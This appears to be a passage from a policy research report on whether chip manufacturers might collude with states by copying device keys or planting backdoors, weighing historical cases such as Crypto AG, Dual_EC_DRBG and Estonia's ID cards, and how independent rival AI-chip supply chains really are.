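How far a cloud customer or treaty inspector can rely on a chip's root of trust depends on how likely the manufacturer is to collude and how long it could expect to go undetected. If collusion is very unlikely, adding a second manufacturer's processor or putting a team of inspectors in the factory may not be worth the cost.

### What a manufacturer stands to lose

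The case for trusting manufacturers is mainly commercial. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) puts Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion. If customers learned that the company had copied their chips' keys for a spy agency, it could lose foreign sales worth far more than any agency would plausibly pay. Customers might also sue. And everyone who knew about the scheme would have to keep quiet, including people who later quarrelled with the company or left it.

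The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the secret in any year. With *n* people and *t* years:

```
P(the secret comes out) = 1 − 0.999^(n × t)
```

Over ten years, the chance of exposure is about 5% if 5 people are involved, 39% with 50 and 86% with 200. Inserting a Trojan into a chip's design might involve dozens of engineers, but copying a file of device secrets might involve very few people. In Richardson's example of a factory with three shifts, three people could be enough to run the stage where chips receive their first software.

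A state can also change what a manufacturer stands to lose by giving it a legal order, owning it, or paying someone who works there.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work and keep what they know about it secret. In the United States, a court ordered Apple in February 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused publicly, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way in. A large company can therefore resist an order, at least where it can fight the order in court. But the public knew about the Apple order because the government sought it openly. When an order is secret, the company's lawyers may tell staff to stay silent, and an employee who talks may be breaking the law.

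Most of the commercial argument against collusion disappears when an intelligence agency owns the company, since the agency may care more about what it can read than about profits. A bribe also gets around the argument, because the employee keeps the money while the employer bears most of the loss if customers find out.

### The public record

The best-known cases differ in how much anyone has proved:

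| Case | What happened or allegedly happened | How it came out | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines | American and West German intelligence secretly owned the company from 1970 and rigged its machines | Journalists obtained a classified CIA history and published it in 2020 | Proven collusion |
| SIM cards from Gemalto and other suppliers | British and American spies intercepted the cards' keys in 2010 | Edward Snowden leaked documents, which journalists published in 2015 | Theft |
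| Estonian identity cards, made by Gemalto | Private keys came from outside the chip, on cards renewed between 2012 and 2017 | A researcher compared public keys, and the authorities announced the problem in 2018 | Breach of procedure |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers | The US National Security Agency (NSA) allegedly built in a way to predict the numbers | Researchers noticed the possibility in 2007, and leaks in 2013 strengthened the suspicion | Unproven allegation |
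| Nvidia's H20, an AI chip | The chip allegedly contained a backdoor | A Chinese regulator raised the matter publicly in 2025 | Unproven allegation |

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to about 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, rigged the machines so that the two agencies could easily break the codes. According to Crypto Museum, they jointly owned the company from 12 June 1970, each with half the shares. The BND left in 1994, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. About 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s came from these machines, according to Daily Sabah (2020), which cites reports on the CIA's history of the operation.

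The Crypto AG case is the clearest evidence that a manufacturer can betray its customers for decades. According to a Washington Post article republished by Bunk History, the CIA's history of the operation names the company executives who carried it out. In 2020, a Swiss parliamentary investigation found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the arrangement and benefited from it.

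Suspicion arose much earlier. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on spying charges. Coffee or Die, an American magazine, reports that after his release he claimed the machines contained a backdoor, and that the company fired him. The CIA went on running the business for more than 20 years. A manufacturer can evidently survive an accusation that nobody can prove, which weakens the argument that fear of losing sales deters collusion. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, but some countries friendly to them did.

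Unlike Crypto AG, a leading chip designer is a listed company worth trillions of dollars, and nobody could secretly buy half of it. But a chip also passes through smaller firms that package, test or provision it, and an agency might be able to buy one of those.

### A random-number standard with a possible trapdoor

NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, one of the two suspect standards that Aarne and Petrie mention, in 2006. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. In simplified form:

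```
output     = state × Q
next state = state × P
```

Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a secret number d and made P equal to d × Q. Multiplying an output by d then gives the generator's next state, and with it every later number:

```
d × output = d × state × Q = state × P = next state
```

The actual generator discards a small part of each output, so an attacker would have to try tens of thousands of possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Anyone without d would see numbers that look almost random and could not feasibly work out d from the two points.

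Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. Snowden's leaks in 2013 made it look much more likely that the NSA had exploited it. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In 2014, NIST announced that it was removing the generator from the standard.

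The circumstantial evidence is strong, but nobody has publicly produced d or proved that the NSA kept it. If the NSA did keep it, RSA could have shipped a backdoor without knowing. A chip maker that followed a rigged standard could do the same, and none of its employees would have a secret to reveal.

### Stolen SIM-card keys

A SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company has to hold a copy so that its network can recognise the card. The card maker therefore sends the phone company a file of keys with each batch. This resembles the provisioning method in which a silicon supplier and a device maker share a seed.

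The Intercept (2015) reported, citing documents leaked by Snowden, that Britain's GCHQ and the NSA had collected these files in 2010. The agencies searched engineers' private emails and Facebook accounts to find out who handled the keys, then intercepted the files on the way to phone companies. Some suppliers sent the files with weak encryption or none. In one slide, GCHQ also claimed access to what it believed was the entire network of Gemalto, the world's largest SIM-card maker.

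Six days later, Gemalto (2015) concluded that the operation had probably happened but that the attackers had reached only its office networks, where it did not store keys. It had noticed two sophisticated attacks in 2010 but could not identify who was behind them. Gemalto also pointed out that it had never sold cards to the Somali phone company that lost 300,000 keys. According to one table in the leaked documents, only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM suppliers.

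Gemalto spent only six days investigating a five-year-old break-in, and it had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. But its points about Somalia and the table are specific, and they suggest that many of the keys came from elsewhere. The leaked documents are good evidence of theft, but weaker evidence of how much the agencies took from Gemalto itself.

Simple precautions helped. GCHQ failed to collect keys for Pakistani networks, which were a priority, and guessed that those networks transferred keys more securely. Gemalto confirmed that they did. Encrypting the files protected them from thieves but could not have stopped Gemalto from handing over the keys.

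A Gemalto executive told The Intercept that, as far as he knew, neither agency had ever asked the company for keys. The Intercept notes that the agencies could have bribed or blackmailed an employee, but that this would have carried a substantial risk of exposure. An agency that can steal keys quietly has less reason to seek a partner. That is a fair reason not to expect much collusion, but it does little to reassure a verifier, whose problem is that someone has a copy of the key, however they got it.

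### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts and vote online. The state's contract with Gemalto required each card's chip to generate its own private key, which was never supposed to leave the chip.

In May 2014 Arnis Paršovs of the University of Tartu gave a seminar on what a dishonest card issuer could do. The attacks described in his slides, *Identity Card Key Generation in the Malicious Card Issuer Model* (Paršovs, 2014), include copying a private key before loading it into the card and making the random number generator predictable. He didn't know that some Estonian cards were already receiving keys from outside the chip.

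Paršovs later found the evidence in the state's public collection of card certificates. Some cards had identical public keys, which should never happen if each chip draws its own random numbers. Someone had loaded the same private key into different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other (Paršovs, 2020, *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*).

Paršovs told the authorities in February 2017. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that the state then asked the software company Cybernetica to check his claim. Cybernetica found statistical patterns in the public keys that the chips themselves were extremely unlikely to have produced, and traced 74,581 affected cards. About 12,500 of these were still valid when the authorities announced the problem in May 2018, and the state revoked their certificates.

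Cybernetica's Arne Ansper thought Gemalto had probably wanted to save time, because a chip could take minutes to generate a key. The same commercial pressure makes key injection attractive in other factories. Gemalto denied any violation, but the police said in ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* that the breach required the company's knowledge and deliberate action. Even if the police were right, a deliberate shortcut is not collusion, and nobody has identified a partner who received the keys. The official notice, id.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, reported no known misuse, but Ansper was not sure anyone could establish whether keys had been stolen.

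The aftermath tests the argument from liability. Estonia sued Gemalto for €152 million in September 2018, and the company called the amount disproportionate. Postimees' *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions* later reported that the police would probably have to write off much of a €20 million claim against Gemalto. A manufacturer can face a serious lawsuit for mishandling keys, but the customer may wait years and recover far less than it asked for.

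Harrik, who interviewed Paršovs and an Estonian official, reported that security audits had missed the practice for five years. The official replied that audits check whether an organisation meets its stated requirements and aren't meant to remove every risk.

A careful conspirator would have been harder to catch. Whoever generated the Estonian keys reused some of them, and all of them were RSA keys, which can carry traces of the program that generated their prime numbers. AMD uses elliptic-curve keys for attestation. If generated properly, these carry no such traces, because the private key is a random number.

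Having chip makers publish every endorsement certificate would still be worthwhile, because outsiders could look for duplicate keys and compare the number of certificates with the number of chips sold. An unexplained surplus of certificates might reveal false endorsements. A secret copy of a genuine chip's key would not show up, because the copy needs no certificate of its own.

### Accusations about AI chips

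On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (TRT World, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. The regulator did not name the experts or describe a flaw. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents.

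A social media account linked to Chinese state television then claimed that the H20 could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor. *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese article on dientuungdung.vn, reported that Nvidia denied its chips contain any backdoors. The denial proves little, since a colluding company would also deny it, but the accusers offered no public evidence that an independent engineer could test.

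The Chinese concern had a basis in American politics. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Adding a feature that the law openly requires is not collusion, because the manufacturer isn't hiding it. But a foreign buyer could still reasonably worry, because the state would have a legitimate reason to influence the chip's design, and the buyer would have to trust that the feature did only what the law described.

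It is hard to tell how much business, if any, Nvidia later lost because of the accusation against the H20. In January 2026 China restricted imports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the United States had just agreed to let Chinese firms buy. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists several suggested motives, including security concerns, support for Chinese chip makers and bargaining over trade. Chinese companies had already ordered roughly 2 million H200s for the year, worth more than $54 billion, so the accusation had evidently not put them off.

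In a smuggling case from March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian article. If the charges are true, insiders in the AI supply chain secretly worked against the exporting state for money, which is close to the threat that a verifier of chip locations faces.

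American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive has admitted to an affair, reportedly with an executive at the company. The Insider's *NYT*, citing the Financial Times, adds that US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited her. The diversion and the recruitment remain allegations. The case concerns where chips went, and neither article suggests that anyone passed on keys or altered a chip.

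According to The Intercept, the United States has repeatedly accused Huawei, a Chinese company that makes AI chips, of working with Chinese intelligence.

No public evidence shows that an AI chip maker has copied device secrets for someone else, endorsed false keys or planted a backdoor. But the accusations against Nvidia and Huawei show that the US and Chinese governments distrust each other's leading suppliers. That distrust is a problem for any agreement that relies on those suppliers' chips, even if the suspicions are wrong.

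### How much comfort to take from the lack of cases

A verifier can't estimate how common collusion is from the known cases, because nobody knows how many schemes stayed secret. The record is also lopsided, since much of the evidence about Crypto AG, the SIM cards and Dual_EC_DRBG came from leaked American and British documents. Other countries may have done less of this, or their secrets may not have leaked.

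Victims sometimes keep quiet too. Harrik reports that the Estonian authorities found a flaw in 2012 that affected every identity card issued in 2011 and decided to hide the details from the public. Paršovs still did not know those details in 2021.

The lack of known cases among AI chips is mildly reassuring at best, because the chips are so new. Nvidia's H100, its first accelerator with confidential computing, dates from 2022. Suppose a verifier starts with a 10% suspicion that a manufacturer has been colluding for four years. Using the earlier assumption about leaks, the verifier can work out how far four quiet years should reduce that suspicion:

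| People who know | Chance that the secret is still safe after four years | Suspicion after four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 9.8% |
| 200 | 45% | 4.8% |

The starting figure of 10% is arbitrary, but the comparison holds for other figures. Silence is some evidence against a large conspiracy but almost none against a small one, and copying keys at provisioning could involve very few people.

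### Collusion that looks like theft or a mistake

If a chip's private key turns up outside the chip, the verifier can't tell from the key alone whether the manufacturer handed it over, a bribed employee copied it, or a foreign agency stole it by breaking into the factory's network. The verifier would revoke the key in each case, but what it should do next depends on the cause. After a theft, an honest manufacturer can improve its security and issue new keys, but new keys from a dishonest manufacturer would be no safer than the old ones.

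A colluding manufacturer has plausible excuses. It can blame hackers for a copied key, a production bottleneck for keys generated outside the chip, or a public standard for a predictable random number generator. These excuses make lawsuits and lost sales deter collusion less, because customers may be less severe with a company that seems careless or unlucky. A verifier could make the excuses less useful by agreeing in advance that certain events, such as a duplicate key, will carry a penalty whatever the cause.

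Paršovs told Harrik that he would prefer a technical design that stays secure even if the card's manufacturer is malicious. He thinks threshold cryptography could help but still needs a lot of research and development.

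## How independent are different manufacturers?

Dividing trust among several manufacturers helps only if no single bribe, court order or design flaw can compromise all of them. Two chips with different brands may still come from the same factory, contain the same licensed circuits and fall under the same government.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Myst's formula multiplies the chips' chances of being bad, which is correct only if those chances are independent. Suppose each of three makers has a 0.1 chance of being dishonest. If they are independent, the chance that all three are dishonest is 0.001. Now add a 0.05 chance of one shared cause that corrupts all three, such as a secret order from a government with power over them:

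```
P(all three dishonest) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051
```

The risk is now about 51 times as high. It is still about 0.050 if each maker's 0.1 already includes the shared cause. The numbers here and in the next two tables are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Makers that must all be dishonest | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
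| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If there is a 5% chance of a shared cause, a second maker is still worth having because it cuts the risk from 14.5% to 6.0%. A third cuts it by less than one more percentage point. A buyer with two makers would do better to look for whatever they share, since halving the chance of the shared cause would bring the risk down to 3.5%, while adding makers exposed to the same cause could never bring it below 5%.

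Sometimes only two of the three makers overlap, for instance because they use the same fabricator:

| Makers exposed to the 5% shared cause | Chance that all three are dishonest | Chance that at least two are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Two | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| Three | 5.1% | 7.7% |

If all three makers are needed to defeat a device, replacing one of them with a maker independent of the other two cuts the risk from 5.1% to 0.6%. If two are enough, as when a device accepts any two approvals out of three, the replacement makes no difference, because the two makers that still overlap can defeat the device together.

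### Where AI chips overlap

Most AI chip designers hire another company to make their chips, and that company is usually TSMC. According to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, TSMC took 75% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 71% in the second quarter of 2025. Samsung had 6%, China's SMIC 5%, Taiwan's UMC 4% and America's GlobalFoundries 3%. If three designers each picked a contract chipmaker at random in proportion to these shares, the chance that all three picked TSMC would be 42%.

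TSMC's share depends on how analysts define the market. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, also counts companies that make their own non-memory chips, and expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026. Both figures include ordinary chips for products such as phones, so they probably understate TSMC's share of advanced AI chips. Zeng names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as sources of the demand for advanced processes. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that AI processors kept TSMC's 3-nanometre and 4- and 5-nanometre lines fully booked. A verifier who ran the same work on an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip would therefore probably be comparing two chips made by TSMC.

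TSMC has competitors. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But those were processors for laptops and phones, and Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still has to improve its yield, the share of its chips that work, to win advanced orders.

Chips from the same fabricator don't share every risk. Nvidia and AMD design their chips separately, and in NIST's example a malicious designer was more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. Someone at TSMC who wanted a Trojan in both companies' chips would have to alter two different layouts. But Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single rogue process engineer, or a thief who intercepts design files on their way to the factory, could also change a chip. Either would need access to only one company to threaten both designers' products.

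AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks mounted beside the processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK hynix 50% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, so two South Korean companies supply more than four-fifths of it. Ordinary memory has a sizeable fourth supplier, China's CXMT, which had 9% in the third quarter according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Memory makers don't normally handle a chip's device secret, so a dishonest one would threaten the data more than the keys.

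Some companies have several roles. Samsung makes memory, fabricates chips for other designers, and makes smart-card chips. A buyer could add a Samsung security chip to check an American accelerator without noticing that Samsung had supplied the accelerator's memory.

### Less visible suppliers

*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) observes that many chip companies rely on circuit blocks from other firms and on outside vendors at several stages. These shared suppliers differ in how much harm they could do:

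| What rival chips may share | What a dishonest supplier could do | How serious it is for a root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit blocks | Put the same weakness in every chip that uses the block | Very serious if the block generates random numbers or handles keys |
| Design software | Alter a circuit while turning code into a layout | Serious, but inspectors may find the change by comparing the layout with the code |
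| Packaging and test firms | Read secrets before the chip's protections are in place, or pass bad chips | Very serious if the firm also provisions the chips |
| Certificate authority | Endorse false chips | Usually limited to one chip company, unless a contractor serves several |
| Lithography machines | Delay or stop production | Slight for secrecy, because the machine prints whatever pattern the factory gives it |

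The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. This gives governments a way to restrict production, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists the machines and silicon wafers among what they could control. But a lithography company would find it hard to plant a useful backdoor in a circuit it didn't design. A shared random number generator deserves more attention, even if it occupies a tiny part of the chip, because it could make several manufacturers' keys predictable at once.

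### Governments that can reach several makers

A government can order any company on its territory to cooperate, so switching fabricators may not remove this shared cause of collusion. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts the ten largest contract chipmakers' combined share of revenue at 96.5% in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's figures, added up by the companies' home countries, give Taiwanese firms about 78% of the market, Chinese firms 8.5%, South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and America's GlobalFoundries 3.2%. A designer who left TSMC for UMC would still depend on a company under Taiwanese law. A factory abroad is also subject to the law of the country where it is located.

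The proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) depend on this legal reach. They include a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would together host all production of the latest AI chips. The members could require location checks, limits on networking or remote enforcement in every new chip. But governments that can impose an open requirement on every manufacturer might also be able to impose a secret one, which a buyer outside the group could not avoid by switching manufacturers.

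*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the AI chip supply chain as narrow and therefore easy to monitor, while Ilhan and colleagues argue that its concentration makes the integrity of chips hard to verify. Both can be right, because inspectors can count chips more easily if they come from a few factories, but may have no comparable chip from elsewhere to help them check for a backdoor. A treaty body that can't find independent makers might do better to watch the few existing factories closely.

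### Security chips come from more places

A chip that only stores keys and signs messages doesn't need the latest manufacturing process. Several of the ten companies in TrendForce's ranking, including Israel's Tower and China's HuaHong, specialise in older or specialised processes. Mavroudis and colleagues recommend that buyers of ready-made chips choose smart-card makers with their own factories, such as Infineon, because these buyers have little other way to know where a chip came from.

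A treaty body could plausibly obtain one security chip from Infineon in Germany, one from Samsung in South Korea and one from a Chinese company that uses HuaHong. If each supplier used the factory it named, no two chips would share a designer, a fabricator or a government. This is much closer to what Mavroudis and colleagues call "non-crossing supply chains" than any set of leading AI chips could be. But a company that owns a factory may still have some of its chips made elsewhere, so the treaty body would have to check the particular model.

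Diversification is therefore more promising for a split signing key than for AI chips that check each other's answers. Guarantee processors fall somewhere in between. They could be separate chips, but a guarantee processor that encrypts an AI chip's traffic and rechecks some of its work needs far more computing power than a smart card has, and fewer factories could make one.

A verifier with its own equipment has an easier task because it can look for one supplier it trusts. Baker and colleagues mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as one way to obtain such chips. Their most demanding security measures are for hardware from an untrusted supplier that the inspected party operates.

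### One open design or several closed ones

Rival manufacturers can also share a design on purpose, as the companies behind Caliptra have done. Any flaw that Mjolnir and other reviewers miss could then end up in all their chips. But Aarne and Petrie argue that commercial chip makers often compromise on security testing to save time, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. They expect a patient, open process with expert reviewers to produce significantly more secure chips.

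Whether open or closed designs are better depends on how many chips the buyer uses. Suppose a closed design has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and public review cuts this to 2% for an open design.

| Device | Separate closed designs | One shared open design |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 2% |
| Two chips, which must both fail | 1% | 2% |
| Three chips, which must all fail | 0.1% | 2% |

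The open design is better for a buyer of single chips. For a device that splits its key among three chips, separate closed designs are better unless public review can cut the chance of a flaw in the open design below 0.1%. This comparison somewhat favours closed designs because it assumes they have nothing in common. Their designers may have licensed the same circuit block or copied the same code, just as the four wallet brands used the same cryptographic library.

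Rival blocs could write separate designs to one public specification, which would avoid shared coding errors. The specification could still contain a weakness, as critics suspect of Dual_EC_DRBG. Sharing a design has no effect on whether a manufacturer keeps copies of its device secrets, so two companies that use Caliptra but provision their chips separately remain independent in that respect.

### What real diversity costs

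Each additional design needs its own reviewers. Aarne and Petrie note that open hardware projects typically have few resources, although governments and philanthropists could change that. Three poorly reviewed designs could be less secure than two good ones, especially if any two bad chips are enough to defeat the device.

Different manufacturers' security features are also hard to use together. Aarne and Petrie explain that companies often build these features into their other proprietary systems, so competitors can't easily copy them. AI chips from different designers may round numbers differently, which makes their outputs harder to compare.

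Lower volume raises the price of each chip, though perhaps not by much for a small one. Suppose designing and certifying a security chip costs $50 million. Spread over 4 million devices, that is $12.50 per device. Putting three separately designed chips in every device would raise this to $37.50, or about 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, excluding the cost of making and fitting the chips. Moving the accelerator itself to a second fabricator would be much harder, because the designer would have to produce a new layout for a different process.

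Independence can also come from methods that don't rely on chips. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering alongside technical checks. A dishonest fabricator can't disable the non-technical methods with a hardware Trojan, but they may still fail, because their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

### Testing two supply chains

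A buyer or treaty body could test a pair of chips in four steps:

1. Choose the guarantee that matters, such as keeping the signing key secret.
2. For each chip, list every company, site, shared component and government that could break that guarantee alone.
3. Look for any name on both lists. If there is one, the chips are not independent for that guarantee.
4. Check the lists against contracts, factory records and ownership registers, and image a few chips to confirm the claimed design and process.

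The lists should include the owners of small contractors, and the body should repeat the check whenever a supplier changes owners or moves production. It could allow some weak connections between manufacturers, such as shared lithography machines, because requiring separate ones would rule out almost every pair of advanced chips.

On public evidence, three possible pairs would do as follows:

| Test | Nvidia and AMD AI chips | Nvidia and Huawei AI chips | Infineon and Samsung security chips |
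|---|---|---|---|
| Different fabricators | Fail | Probably pass, if SMIC made Huawei's chip | Pass, if each company used its own factory |
| Separate designs and licensed blocks | Uncertain, since both companies back Caliptra | Uncertain until both disclose their licensed blocks | Uncertain until both disclose their licensed blocks |
| Separate packaging, testing and provisioning | Doubtful, since TSMC also packages AI chips | Uncertain without factory records | Uncertain without factory records |
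| No government with legal power over both designers | Fail | Probably pass | Probably pass, though both governments are American allies |

None of these pairs could pass every test today unless the manufacturers opened their records. The security chips are the most promising because a buyer could request that access as a condition of a fairly small order. Nvidia and Huawei are more convincing rivals, but both governments restrict trade in advanced AI chips, so few operators could buy large numbers from both.

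Two manufacturers could pass the tests and still have agreed to collude, because the tests would show only that no single party could corrupt both chips. The body should therefore also prefer companies whose governments would gain by exposing each other.
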